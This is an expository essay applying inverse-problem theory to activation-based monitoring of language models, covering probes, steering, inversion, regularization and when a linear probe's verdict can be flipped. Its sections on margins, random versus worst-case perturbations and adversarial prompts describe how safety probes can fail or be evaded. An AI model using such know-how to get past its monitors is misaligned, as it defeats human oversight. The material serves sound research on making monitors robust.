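# Ill-conditioning of representation maps and the reliability of activation-based monitoring

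## Activations, the tools that use them, and what stability means

Activation-based monitoring checks a language model by its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, as well as by its words. A small classifier can take activations as input and flag, for example, a request for help with a cyberattack. Researchers also edit activations to change a model's behavior and try to reconstruct the text that produced them. All three practices rely on maps between text, activations and outputs. Such a map can be ill-conditioned, meaning that a small error in the input can become a large error in the result. The mathematics of inverse problems, already used in medical imaging and geophysics, describes when this happens. How far this mathematics applies to monitors is less obvious, because a monitor does not have to reconstruct anything.

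### From a sentence to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, it might split "The river flooded the town." into six tokens: "The", "river", "flooded", "the", "town" and the full stop. The model looks up a vector for each token and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this process that most later work uses. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. (The layer counts below refer to whole blocks, each containing an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network.)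 Attention is the part that moves information between positions, and in these models information moves only forwards. So the vector at "flooded" can carry information about the river but not the town, and only the vector at the full stop can depend on the whole sentence.

Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the smallest Llama 3 model has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In that model, our six tokens produce 192 activations, which contain 786,432 numbers in total.

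A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to try to make an activation's 4,096 raw numbers easier for people to interpret. It is a small network whose encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each non-zero entry. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the idea to the hypothesis that activations are approximately sums of many such directions, each standing for a feature that a person could name. For our sentence, we might hope to find one direction for rivers and another for disasters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the decomposition as approximate. This matters for stability because replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction already perturbs it.

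### The tools as maps

The representation map takes a text to the activation it produces at a given layer. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many texts, so the activations that occur naturally are a finite set of points in a space of thousands of dimensions. Because texts are discrete, wording cannot change by an infinitesimal amount, so differentiating the map requires letting the token vectors vary continuously, through values that match no token.

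A probe classifies text using a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. The probe takes the activations x at one layer in the middle of the model, computes the product w·x with a learned weight vector w at each token, averages the products over the tokens and adds a constant b. A standard function then maps the total to a score between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Training chooses w and b so that the scores match the labels on a set of example texts.

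Probes are attractive because they add little to the cost of running a service, since they reuse activations that the model has to compute anyway. Having another language model check every exchange can double that cost if the checker is as capable as the model it checks. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probes performed comparably to medium-sized language models acting as monitors, while using about a millionth of the compute. Google already runs probes of this kind on Gemini.

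Steering relies on how the model's remaining layers map an activation to the output. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines steering as adding a multiple of a fixed vector v to the activation at every token position. Usually v is a difference of means, which is the average activation over prompts that show some trait minus the average over prompts that lack it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) approximates the effect of small edits with the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The output then moves by roughly the steering strength times Jv. J may send some directions, which form its null space, to zero. Adding one of these to v doesn't change the output to first order, so two quite different steering vectors can have the same effect.

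Inversion runs the representation map backwards, from activations to text. The goal may be to recover the exact input or only a description of it in words. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for exact recovery. Suppose someone has the model and a copy of the activations at all six positions of our sentence. They run the model with each vocabulary token in first place and keep the one whose activation matches the copy, which is "The". With "The" fixed, they try every token in second place and find "river", and they continue this way to the full stop. Activations computed on two different computers rarely agree to the last digit, so the procedure needs a tolerance, which is safe only if no wrong token's activation falls inside it.

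### Well-posed, ill-posed, ill-conditioned

In an inverse problem one knows the result of a process and wants the cause. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, write it as recovering u from f = Au + ε, where A is the forward process and ε is measurement noise. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in 1902. In its modern form it makes three demands:

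- a solution exists for whatever data one might be given;
- there is only one solution;
- the solution depends continuously on the data.

A problem that fails any of the three conditions is ill-posed. (*Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) credits a later author with the full three-part statement.)

Continuity is usually the first condition to fail. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) works through the example of deblurring a photograph. Blur suppresses fine detail, so deblurring has to amplify it. This also amplifies the camera's noise, which contains a lot of fine detail.

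Differentiation has the same problem, and the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose you want the slope of a measured curve, and the measurement contains a ripple of height 0.001. If the ripple completes 100 cycles over the interval, the slope is off by up to 0.63. At 10,000 cycles, a ripple of the same height makes the slope off by up to 63. The error can grow without limit as the ripple gets finer, so the problem is ill-posed. If the curve is stored on a computer as 1,001 points, the ripple can't be arbitrarily fine, so the worst-case error is finite and all three of Hadamard's conditions hold. But Bednarski and Roith show that the worst-case amplification is still above 1,000.

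This second situation is called ill-conditioning. A problem is ill-posed if it fails at least one of the three conditions, whereas ill-conditioning is a matter of degree. An ill-conditioned problem has a unique answer that varies continuously with the data, but the data may be too inaccurate for that answer to be useful.

When recovering text from activations, existence can fail. Mishra and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that a steered activation almost surely equals no activation that any prompt produces. Uniqueness seems to hold, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. Continuity holds trivially, because the natural activations are finitely many separate points and any function on such a set is continuous. Hadamard's conditions therefore leave out what matters most in practice, which is how wide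 the gaps between those points are compared with the error in the copy. Proving that no two points coincide doesn't give a useful lower limit on the gaps.

### Amplification and compression

Discussions of fragile representations often conflate the risks of amplification and compression. A map that amplifies makes its output sensitive to small changes in its input. Compression keeps changes in the output small, but attempts to recover the input from that output are prone to large errors.

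A map can enlarge errors when it is applied or when it is inverted, as two simple maps on pairs of numbers show. The stretching map multiplies the first number by 100 and leaves the second alone. It turns an error of 0.01 in the first number into an error of 1, but its inverse never enlarges an error. The squashing map leaves the first number alone and divides the second by 100. It never enlarges an error, but recovering the input turns an error of 0.01 in the second output into an error of 1. Both maps have a condition number of 100, which is the ratio of the largest stretch factor to the smallest, so a large condition number alone does not show whether errors grow when the map is applied or when it is inverted.

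Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) explain in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that, for linear classifiers, forward stability depends on the largest stretch factor, while stability of the inverse depends on the smallest stretch factor and the null space. In general, neither kind of stability constrains the other. In their extreme case, a classifier gives the same output for every input, so no perturbation can change the output and nobody can learn anything about the input from it. Compression can also cause problems for networks that are invertible in theory. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) describes such networks whose smallest stretch factors shrink towards zero with depth, until ordinary rounding error makes the inverse unusable.

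A badly conditioned model does not by itself make a probe fragile. A probe computes a score and compares it with a threshold, without explicitly inverting anything, so its classification changes only if a perturbation moves the score across the threshold. For example, if a probe placed after the squashing map uses only the first number, the condition number of 100 does not affect its classifications.

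Compression can still make a probe less reliable, though. Suppose the property of interest is in the second number, which the map shrank. To produce the same spread of scores as before, the probe needs a weight 100 times larger, which also magnifies any noise added after the shrinking by a factor of 100. The probe is then performing a small part of the unstable inversion. In the limit, where the map shrinks the number to zero, the information is lost. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that image networks can be both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too invariant to relevant ones. The class-specific content of almost any image could be altered without changing the hidden activations, so no probe on those activations could have detected the difference. To assess a monitor, we therefore need to know whether the model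 compresses the particular distinction that the monitor needs, which we can't determine from a condition number for the whole model.

### Where perturbations come from

Rounding is the mildest source of variation in activations. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the last digits. That order can depend on how many requests a server processes together, called the batch size. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the batch size, in a common 16-bit format, and found that activations at the end of the prompt typically moved by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length, depending on the model. Such tests give evidence about small, undirected noise, and they need no new labels because one can compare a probe's outputs on the same text across two runs. Rounding can also make the model generate a different word, after which the probe's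 input is a different text. Khatri rightly counts these cases separately.

A natural shift in the kind of text gives a probe a new population of activations, rather than slightly changing individual ones. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes they had trained on short prompts did not generalise well to long ones. The evidence in such cases is error rates on labelled examples. A high error rate may be due to poor conditioning, but it may just as easily mean that the training data was inadequate for learning the right distinction.

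Researchers can also edit activations directly. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), for example, rotates an activation towards a chosen direction while holding its length fixed, and records the smallest angle at which the downstream response passes a threshold. Such experiments give researchers the most control and come closest to the mathematics, because the researchers set both the size and the direction of the perturbation. But the result of Mishra and colleagues implies that the edited activation may be one that no text can produce, so a large response may not correspond to anything a user could cause by typing.

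An attacker who controls only the prompt can reach only the activations that real prompts produce, but can search among them for the worst case. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a weakness may remain undiscovered if the attack fails. Tolerance of random noise is little evidence of robustness to attack. In 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so a probe can tolerate a lot of noise and still fail under a much smaller perturbation along its own weight vector.

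## Theory of unstable inverse problems and their regularization

The theory of inverse problems is most complete for linear maps, where the forward process is a matrix A. The task is then to recover x, despite the noise e, from the data

y = Ax + e.

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), for example, x is the image of the patient's brain, A describes what the scanner measures, and y is the list of readings. When someone recovers text from a language model's activations, x is the text and y is an activation. The map from text to activation isn't linear, but the linear theory shows where large errors come from and what can prevent them.

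### How inversion magnifies noise

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix A into independent one-dimensional pieces. Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a singular value s, and A turns v into s times u. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Applying A to a vector x therefore splits x into components along the input directions, multiplies each component by its s, and places the result along the corresponding u.

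To invert A, we divide the component of y along each u by s. That component is s times the true component of x, plus the noise along u. The division restores the true component to its original size and multiplies the noise by 1/s.

In matrix form, the squashing map is A = diag(1, 0.01), with singular values 1 and 0.01. If the true signal is x = (1, 1), the noise-free data are (1, 0.01). Suppose the second measurement is too high by 0.01, which is 1% of the length of the data. The data are then (1, 0.02), and inversion gives (1, 2). This solution is off by 1, or about 71% of the length of x, which is 1.41. The same error in the first measurement would give (1.01, 1), which is off by only 0.7%.

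The condition number gives a limit on this growth. Noise e can change the solution by at most ‖e‖/s_min, where s_min is the smallest singular value, and the data can be at most s_max times as long as x. Combining the two inequalities gives

(relative error in the solution) ≤ (s_max / s_min) × (relative error in the data).

The condition number in the example is 100, so a 1% error in the data could cause an error of up to 100% in the solution. The error reaches this limit when the true signal is (1, 0), because the same measurement error makes the recovered signal (1, 1).

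This is a worst case over both the signal and the noise. For random noise with the same variance σ² in every direction, the expected squared error is σ² times the sum of 1/s² over all directions, so a few tiny singular values can dominate it. With a thousand directions at s = 1 and one at s = 0.001, that one contributes 99.9% of the expected squared error. Directions with a singular value of zero make up the null space, or kernel, and y contains no information about the components of x in those directions.

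### Trading noise for bias

Regularization gives up on recovering the weak components in full. Tikhonov regularization, which bears the name of the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, picks the x that minimizes

‖Ax − y‖² + a‖x‖².

The first term rewards agreement with the data, the second penalizes large solutions, and the parameter a sets the balance. Ridge regression in statistics uses the same penalty, which is also common in training probes. In terms of the SVD, the method performs plain inversion and then multiplies each component by a filter factor s²/(s² + a), which is close to 1 where s² is much larger than a and close to 0 where s² is much smaller.

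With a = 0.0001, the filter factor in the example is 0.9999 for the strong direction and 0.5 for the weak one. In the weak direction, the filter halves both the response to noise and the true component, each from 1 to 0.5, because a filter that acts on y cannot separate the signal from the noise. No noise component can now grow by more than a factor of 1/(2√a), or 50, however small the singular values are.

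Truncated SVD inverts the map only along directions whose singular values exceed a threshold and sets all other components of the solution to zero. The table lists each method's estimate of the second number, whose true value is 1.

| Error in the second measurement | Plain inversion | Tikhonov, a = 0.0001 | Truncated SVD, weak direction dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| none | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
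| −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tikhonov regularization gets the right answer in the top row only because the bias and the noise happen to cancel. If errors of +0.01 and −0.01 are equally likely, its mean squared error is 0.5, against 1 for each of the other methods. Every method fails in the bottom row because an error of −0.01 makes the data (1, 0), the same data that the signal (1, 0) would have produced without noise.

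The strength of the regularization is usually a free choice. One rule for choosing it, the discrepancy principle, is to increase a until the solution misses the data by about the size of the noise. A closer fit would mostly reproduce noise, and a looser one would discard signal that the data support. With the data (1, 0.02) and a = 0.0001, the regularized solution predicts measurements of (0.9999, 0.01), which miss the data by 0.01. This is about the size of the noise, so the principle leads to almost exactly this value of a. For truncated SVD, it leads to keeping both directions, because dropping the weak one leaves a misfit of 0.02, which is larger than the noise.

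The rule depends on a good estimate of the size of the noise, which is available for only some sources of error in activations. The shifts that Khatri measured after changing the batch size, for instance, happen to be close to the 1% in this example. Nobody can give a comparable figure in advance for a deliberate attack.

### Limiting the candidates

The Tikhonov penalty favors small solutions, which is rather weak outside knowledge. More specific knowledge can remove the instability altogether. If we know that the two numbers in the example are equal, the candidates are the vectors (t, t), which produce the data (t, 0.01t). The best fit to the measured (1, 0.02) is then t = 1.0001. The error falls from 71% to 0.01% with the same matrix and noise.

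Mathematicians call this conditional stability. It requires a constant c > 0 such that

‖Ax − Ax′‖ ≥ c‖x − x′‖

for every pair of candidates x and x′, though not necessarily for every pair of vectors. Over all vectors, the best possible c in the example is the smallest singular value, 0.01. Over the candidates (t, t) it is 0.71. Knowing instead that the first number equals 1 would not have helped, because the remaining candidates differ from one another only in the weak direction. What counts is whether the knowledge rules out pairs of candidates that A can barely tell apart.

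The condition number cannot measure the ambiguity of an inverse problem. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that this ambiguity depends on the set of signals of interest, while the condition number of a linear map does not.

A restriction can even compensate for a null space. An instrument that measures only the differences between three numbers cannot distinguish (5, 0, 0) from (6, 1, 1) or (0, −5, −5), because adding the same amount to all three numbers leaves the differences unchanged. But if we know that at most one of the numbers is non-zero, only (5, 0, 0) remains. Compressed sensing, which recovers images from few measurements, builds on this idea. It assumes that the signal is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero in a suitable representation. It also needs the robust null space property, which roughly requires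 vectors in or near the null space of A to spread their weight over many entries. Two sparse signals can then have similar measurements only if the signals are similar. In lecture slides, Antun and Colbrook call this kernel awareness for sparse vectors.

When the solution is known to belong to a discrete set, recovery is exact for small errors but can fail badly for larger ones. Suppose each number in the running example is either 0 or 1. There are four candidates, and the closest two produce data that are 0.01 apart. If the measurement error is smaller than 0.005, choosing the candidate whose data are closest to the measurements always gives the exact solution. This holds for an error of 0.004 in the second measurement, which would make plain inversion wrong by 28%. Beyond 0.005 there is no guarantee, and the solution can be off by 71% or more. Texts also form a discrete set, so recovering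 them from activations has the same kind of threshold.

### The troublesome kernel

In practice, people often don't know the set of candidates well enough to write it down, so they train a neural network on examples and hope that it learns the set. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) studies how this can fail in imaging. Its theorems cover any reconstruction method, with or without a neural network.

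Let Ψ be a continuous map that takes measurements to reconstructions. Suppose there are two signals x and x′ and a small number η such that

- Ψ reconstructs x from Ax with an error below η;
- Ψ reconstructs x′ from Ax′ with an error below η;
- the measurements Ax and Ax′ are at most η apart.

The two reconstructions must then be at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, although the inputs to Ψ differ by at most η. So Ψ magnifies some small change in the data by a factor of at least

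(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η.

The proof is little more than this subtraction. In the running example, let x = (1, 1), x′ = (1, 0) and η = 0.01. Plain inversion recovers both signals perfectly, and the formula gives a magnification of at least 98; the true value is 100. The magnification grows without limit as η shrinks, so greater accuracy on such a pair means less stability. If x − x′ lies exactly in the null space, both signals give the same measurements, so no map can recover both.

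This also explains one way a reconstruction can contain false detail. If x is a healthy brain and x′ is the same brain with a lesion, some measurement error no larger than η makes Ψ reconstruct the lesion in the healthy patient. Gottschling and colleagues call such realistic but false features hallucinations. A more general form of the theorem shows that Ψ is also unstable if it reconstructs x well and x′ badly when their measurements are nearly the same.

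Stability doesn't prevent hallucination, however. Suppose that Ψ never magnifies a change in the data by more than a factor L, and that it recovers to within δ an image containing some detail. If the detail contributes at most δ to the measurements, Ψ will also insert it when reconstructing the same image without the detail. For every measurement error up to δ, that reconstruction differs from the image with the detail by at most (1 + 2L)δ. In the running example, a method could copy the first measurement and always return 1 for the second number. This method is perfectly accurate on (1, 1) and never magnifies an error in the data, but it also returns (1, 1) when given data from (1, 0).

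Gottschling and colleagues produced this effect with a network that reconstructs MRI images from 20% of the full set of measurements. They added two artificial details to a brain image: a Mickey Mouse figure that lay in the null space, and a thumb that clearly affected the measurements. They trained the network to recover the image with both details, then gave it measurements of the brain without them. Mickey Mouse appeared in the reconstruction and the thumb did not, as the theory predicts.

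Null spaces in imaging are large. If a scanner takes a quarter of the measurements for an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the null space has 49,152 of the 65,536 dimensions. Many pairs of images therefore differ mostly in ways the scanner cannot detect. Not necessarily many of these pairs are realistic brain images, which is why the set of candidate images matters so much.

Gottschling and colleagues proved that more training data can't solve the problem on its own. For any finite collection of images on which Ψ does well, which may include both the training set and the test set, there are infinitely many larger signal sets that contain the collection and on which Ψ hallucinates. If the chance of drawing one of the original images is at most q, then the chance of a hallucination is at least 1 − q. These sets are mathematical constructions, so the result doesn't show that a given scanner hallucinates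 on real patients, but it does show that low error on test images can't rule this out. The same theorem shows that for each of these signal sets there is an algorithm that builds a suitable network for each new measurement and reconstructs every signal in the set accurately. The algorithm needs information about the set that training examples alone don't provide.

Methods that state their assumptions explicitly can do better. If the signals are sparse and A has the robust null space property, the conditions of the instability theorem hold only for signals that are close together, so the theorem does not show that recovery is unstable. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* gives algorithms that compute provably stable networks under conditions typical of MRI, but finds limits on how accurate a stable network can be. Gottschling and colleagues show the same trade-off in an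 experiment with three networks, trained on measurements with no noise, a little noise and a lot of noise respectively. The networks trained with more noise were more stable but less accurate.

### How rare are the bad perturbations?

An instability matters more when many perturbations can trigger it, and Gottschling and colleagues argue that many can. Because Ψ is continuous, any perturbation that causes a large error is surrounded by a ball of perturbations that also cause one. Random noise whose probability density is positive everywhere therefore has a positive probability of landing in that ball. They also show that, for any probability below 1, some Gaussian noise with a mean no larger than η causes the failure with at least that probability.

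This is weaker than the phrase "not rare events" suggests. In thousands of dimensions, a positive probability can be far too small to observe. The high-probability version uses noise whose mean can point straight at the bad perturbation, and, as the paper acknowledges, the theorem gives no information about the size of the variance. Another theorem allows the variance to shrink to zero as the number of measurements grows, but under more restrictive conditions.

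Zero-mean Gaussian noise caused DeepMRI-net, a published MRI network, to remove a real feature from an image. Gaussian noise also produced severe artifacts in AUTOMAP, another published network, when the noise's mean came from worst-case perturbations computed for a different image. So a perturbation direction that is harmful for one input can also be harmful for another. The AUTOMAP artifacts looked unphysical and a radiologist would probably have noticed them, whereas the DeepMRI-net reconstruction looked normal.

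Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical evaluation of commercial software for faster MRI scans, which rated image quality as good or fair in 94.5% of cases but found new artifacts in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, commonly in the brainstem and deep gray matter. The 84.8% figure covers artifacts of every kind, so we can't tell how many come from the mechanism in the theorems.

### Limits on hallucination

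The instability theorem assumes a method that performs well on particular signals. Iagaru and colleagues instead study what the problem allows any method to achieve. Their central object is the feasible set of a measurement y, which contains every candidate signal that could have produced y with an admissible amount of noise. The diameter of this set is the greatest distance between two of its members.

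In the running example, suppose the noise vector has length less than 0.01, the data are (1, 0.01), and the second number to be recovered may be anything from 0 to 2. Nearly every value in that range fits the data, so the diameter of the feasible set is about 2. The best single answer is the midpoint, (1, 1), which can still be off by almost 1. More generally, every reconstruction method has a worst-case error of at least half the largest diameter of the feasible set over all possible measurements.

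The largest diameter is also an upper limit on the worst-case error of any method that returns only candidate signals and gives consistent answers. An answer is consistent if applying the forward map to it reproduces the measurement to within the noise. The worst-case error of such a method is therefore at most twice the best achievable. Such a method also cannot invent a detail larger than the largest diameter. Any detail that a consistent method invents changes the measurement by at most twice the noise level.

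Smaller hallucinations are unavoidable. Iagaru and colleagues proved that a method which returns only candidate signals will hallucinate on some signal if its answer hardly changes as the noise varies, or if it is consistent and its answers for a given measurement lie close together. In both cases the false detail can make the error nearly half the diameter of the feasible set. They conclude that adding noise during training, a popular way to make a network more stable, does not in itself protect against hallucination, though it may reduce hallucinations indirectly by making the network less accurate. Lowering the limit requires changing the problem, by taking better measurements, reducing the noise or narrowing the set of candidates.

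The limits can also be computed from a sample of candidate signals and their measurements. For each measurement, the procedure finds the signals that fit it and records the greatest distance between any two of them, without needing to know the true signal. A finite sample can miss the most distant pair, so the estimate approaches the true diameter from below. A large estimate therefore proves ambiguity, but a small one may only mean that the sample was too sparse.

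### Which assumptions fail for language models

The map from text to activations is not linear, so it has no single set of singular values. The singular values of its Jacobian at a particular text describe only small changes around that text. The core of the instability argument still holds. If we replace Ax with the activation f(x), the same subtraction shows that a method which recovers two very different texts from nearly equal activations must magnify small errors. The limits of Iagaru and colleagues already cover non-linear maps, provided that the maps are continuous and the noise is additive. However, non-linearity makes it harder to find pairs of very different texts with nearly equal activations. In a linear problem, adding a null-space vector to any input leaves the measurements unchanged, whereas the directions that leave a language model's activations unchanged can differ from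 one text to the next.

The theory also assumes that the forward map is known. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the activation for a candidate text and check whether it is consistent with the observed one. A network that has only learned to translate activations into words may never make this check, in which case the upper limit on invented detail doesn't apply to it. If the network outputs a loose description rather than the original wording, it isn't clear what text should be fed back into the model for the check.

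Iagaru and colleagues also need a distance measure under which the differences that matter are large. They acknowledge that for images this takes expert judgment, because hallucination is a fuzzy concept. For text it is at least as hard. "The payment was approved" and "The payment was denied" differ by one word, so mistaking one for the other would be a minor error under a measure that counts changed words.

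The assumption that signals vary continuously fails most completely. If the six token vectors of the sentence about the river could take any values in the smallest Llama 3 model, the input would have 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 dimensions, while the activation at the full stop has 4,096. The Jacobian would have a null space of at least 20,480 dimensions, or 83% of the total, compared with 75% in the MRI example, and that one activation could not determine the input. This very large null space is compatible with the uniqueness proof by Nikolaou and colleagues because a step along a null direction almost always leads to vectors that match no tokens and so don't represent a text.

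If the set of texts is finite and the error in an activation is always less than half the smallest gap between activations, every feasible set contains exactly one text, and the error no longer limits accuracy. If the activations of two texts are closer together than twice the largest possible error, some measurements fit both texts, and any method that gives a single answer from such a measurement must be wrong about one of them.

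## Theory of when a probe's verdict can change

A probe only has to place an activation on the correct side of a boundary, so it can tolerate many errors that would ruin a reconstruction. For a linear probe, a short calculation gives the smallest change to an activation that can alter the classification. This distance depends heavily on how the probe was trained. Any smaller change leaves the classification the same, but extending that guarantee from activations to texts is much harder.

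### Distance to the boundary

A linear probe computes the score

s(h) = w·h + b

for an activation h and flags the text if the score is above zero. Adding a perturbation δ to the activation changes the score by w·δ. The size of this change is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, and it is that large only if δ is parallel to w. To bring the score to zero, δ therefore needs a length of at least

|w·h + b| / ‖w‖.

The margin is the distance from h to the boundary, |w·h + b|/‖w‖. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (3, 4), the score w·h + b is 20 and the margin is 4. The perturbation (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4, puts the activation exactly on the boundary. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 200 but doesn't change the margin or any classification, so a high score alone is not evidence of robustness.

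If a probe averages over all T tokens of a text, as in Kramár and colleagues' simplest design, a perturbation at a single token must be T times as large to have the same effect. The perturbation doesn't need to be any larger if it is applied equally at every token.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

In d dimensions, a random perturbation typically moves the score about √d times less than a perturbation of the same length along w. This gives the factor of 64 for the smallest Llama 3 model. If an activation is a distance D from the boundary, a random perturbation of length 10D has less than a one in ten billion chance of changing the classification. At a length of 64D, the chance is about 16%.

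Many perturbations fall between random and worst-case. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. They proved that for a linear classifier this attacker needs a perturbation of length about √(d/m) times D. With control of 1% of the dimensions, the factor is 10. In the Llama example, controlling 41 random directions would reduce the length needed from about 64D to about 10D.

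The result extends to boundaries that curve gently enough. Roughly, a ball with a radius of at least 5d/m times D must be able to touch the boundary from either side. For random noise in 4,096 dimensions, that radius is more than 20,000 times D. Fawzi and colleagues found that their formulas accurately predicted the behavior of several deep image classifiers, but a nonlinear probe on a language model would need its own test.

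The factor of 64 also assumes that the noise is unrelated to w. Rounding errors pass through many layers before they reach a probe, and those layers may amplify errors in some directions far more than in others. If the errors are spread evenly over only 40 directions and w lies in their span, the factor falls to about 6. Measurements are therefore needed to determine how often real noise changes a probe's output.

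### Fitting a probe is an inverse problem

The margin depends on w, which comes from training. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) shows most clearly what training does. It assumes that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary within a class. If both classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier then has

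w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

and a boundary that passes midway between the means.

Finding w means solving Σw = μ₁ − μ₀, a linear inverse problem with Σ as the forward map and the difference in means as the data. The singular values of Σ are the variances along its principal directions. Solving for w divides the difference in means along each of these directions by the variance there, so directions in which activations hardly vary can receive very large weights.

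Suppose each activation has two numbers. Along the broad direction, the variance is 1 and the class means differ by 1. Along the narrow direction, the variance is 0.0001 and the means differ by 0.01. The means are one standard deviation apart in both directions, so both are equally informative. The weight for each direction is the difference in means divided by the variance, which gives 1/1 = 1 for the broad direction and 0.01/0.0001 = 100 for the narrow one.

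The mean activations of the two classes then have scores of +1 and −1. Within each class, the scores have variance 1² × 1 + 100² × 0.0001 = 2. The accuracy is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below 1/√2, which is about 76%. But ‖w‖ is about 100, so moving an activation at either class mean by about 0.01 in the narrow direction is enough to change the probe's verdict.

Regularized discriminant analysis adds a constant λ to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix, so that w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). This penalizes large weights, much as Tikhonov regularization penalizes large solutions. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) notes that the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse when there are too few examples. With 4,096 numbers per activation, this happens with fewer than about 4,000 training examples. Adding λ makes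 the matrix invertible.

| λ | Weights | Accuracy | Distance from a class mean to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 100) | 76% | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | (1, 50) | 75% | 0.015 |
| 0.001 | (1, 9.1) | 71% | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | (0.99, 0.99) | 69% | 0.36 |
| very large | proportional to (1, 0.01) | 69% | 0.50 |

Setting λ to 0.01 makes the average example 36 times harder to flip but lowers accuracy by about seven percentage points. Accuracy falls because the probe now gives almost no weight to the narrow direction, which holds half of the useful information. Every gain in distance in this table comes with some loss of accuracy, although the last step lowers it by only about 0.2 points.

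The bottom row is the difference-of-means probe. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) explains that letting λ tend to zero gives classical LDA, while letting it tend to infinity gives a weight vector parallel to μ₁ − μ₀. Among all linear probes with a boundary midway between the means, the difference-of-means probe puts the class means farthest from the boundary. So the difference of means, which is also the usual way to compute a steering vector, is a very strongly regularized probe even though λ is never set explicitly.

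The best λ depends on the noise expected in use. Adding independent noise of variance λ to each number turns the covariance matrix into Σ + λI, so the regularized probe is the most accurate probe for activations with that much noise. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects both numbers, the unregularized probe's accuracy drops from 76% to 54%, while the probe with λ = 0.01 stays at 69%. An unregularized probe can therefore be more accurate on a clean test set but much less accurate in use.

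Sampling error in the means, however, does no special harm in the narrow direction, because it is small there too. With 200 training examples per class, the estimated difference in means has a standard error of 0.1 in the broad direction and 0.001 in the narrow one. Dividing by the variances turns these into errors of 0.1 and 10 in the weights, which is 10% of the correct weight in both cases. The inversion is dangerous when perturbations don't shrink along with the natural variation.

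*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reached a similar conclusion from its own model with two Gaussian classes. It traces vulnerability to a mismatch between distance measured in the data's standard deviations and the ordinary length that limits the attacker. In the example, a step of 0.01 in the narrow direction is a whole standard deviation for the data but very small in ordinary length. A probe that uses this direction relies on real information about the data that an attacker can easily tamper with.

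### The choice of coordinates

If we multiply the narrow number by 100, both variances and both differences in means become 1, the weights become (1, 1), and the condition number of Σ falls from 10,000 to 1. Every text gets the same score as before and accuracy is still 76%, but the distance from a class mean to the boundary rises from 0.01 to 0.71. The probe is no more robust, because a perturbation of 0.01 in the narrow direction now has length 1. Adding 0.01 to both variances would now barely reduce accuracy, so the effect of a given λ also depends on the units.

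A model's coordinates are partly arbitrary. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider two models that give identical output scores for every input. In each model, a fixed matrix turns the final activation into a score for every vocabulary token. If the final activations span the whole space and these matrices have full rank, exactly one invertible linear map A takes one model's final activations to the other's. If the scores include constant terms, the map may also include a shift, which makes it affine.

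If h′ = Ah, any linear probe with weights w on one model has a counterpart on the other, with weights w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, that gives every text the same score. But w and w′ generally have different lengths, so two models with identical behavior can have probes with identical scores and very different distances to the boundary.

Lee and Kondor use this to argue for probe families that stay the same under every affine change of coordinates. They prove that the only such families with finitely many free parameters are polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the simplest useful case. Probes that may use only a few coordinates don't qualify. In a test with 64-dimensional synthetic data and 20 random changes of coordinates, they converted a full quadratic probe without retraining and reproduced its scores almost exactly. A sparse probe restricted to the same 50 terms as before the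 change did much worse than always predicting the average.

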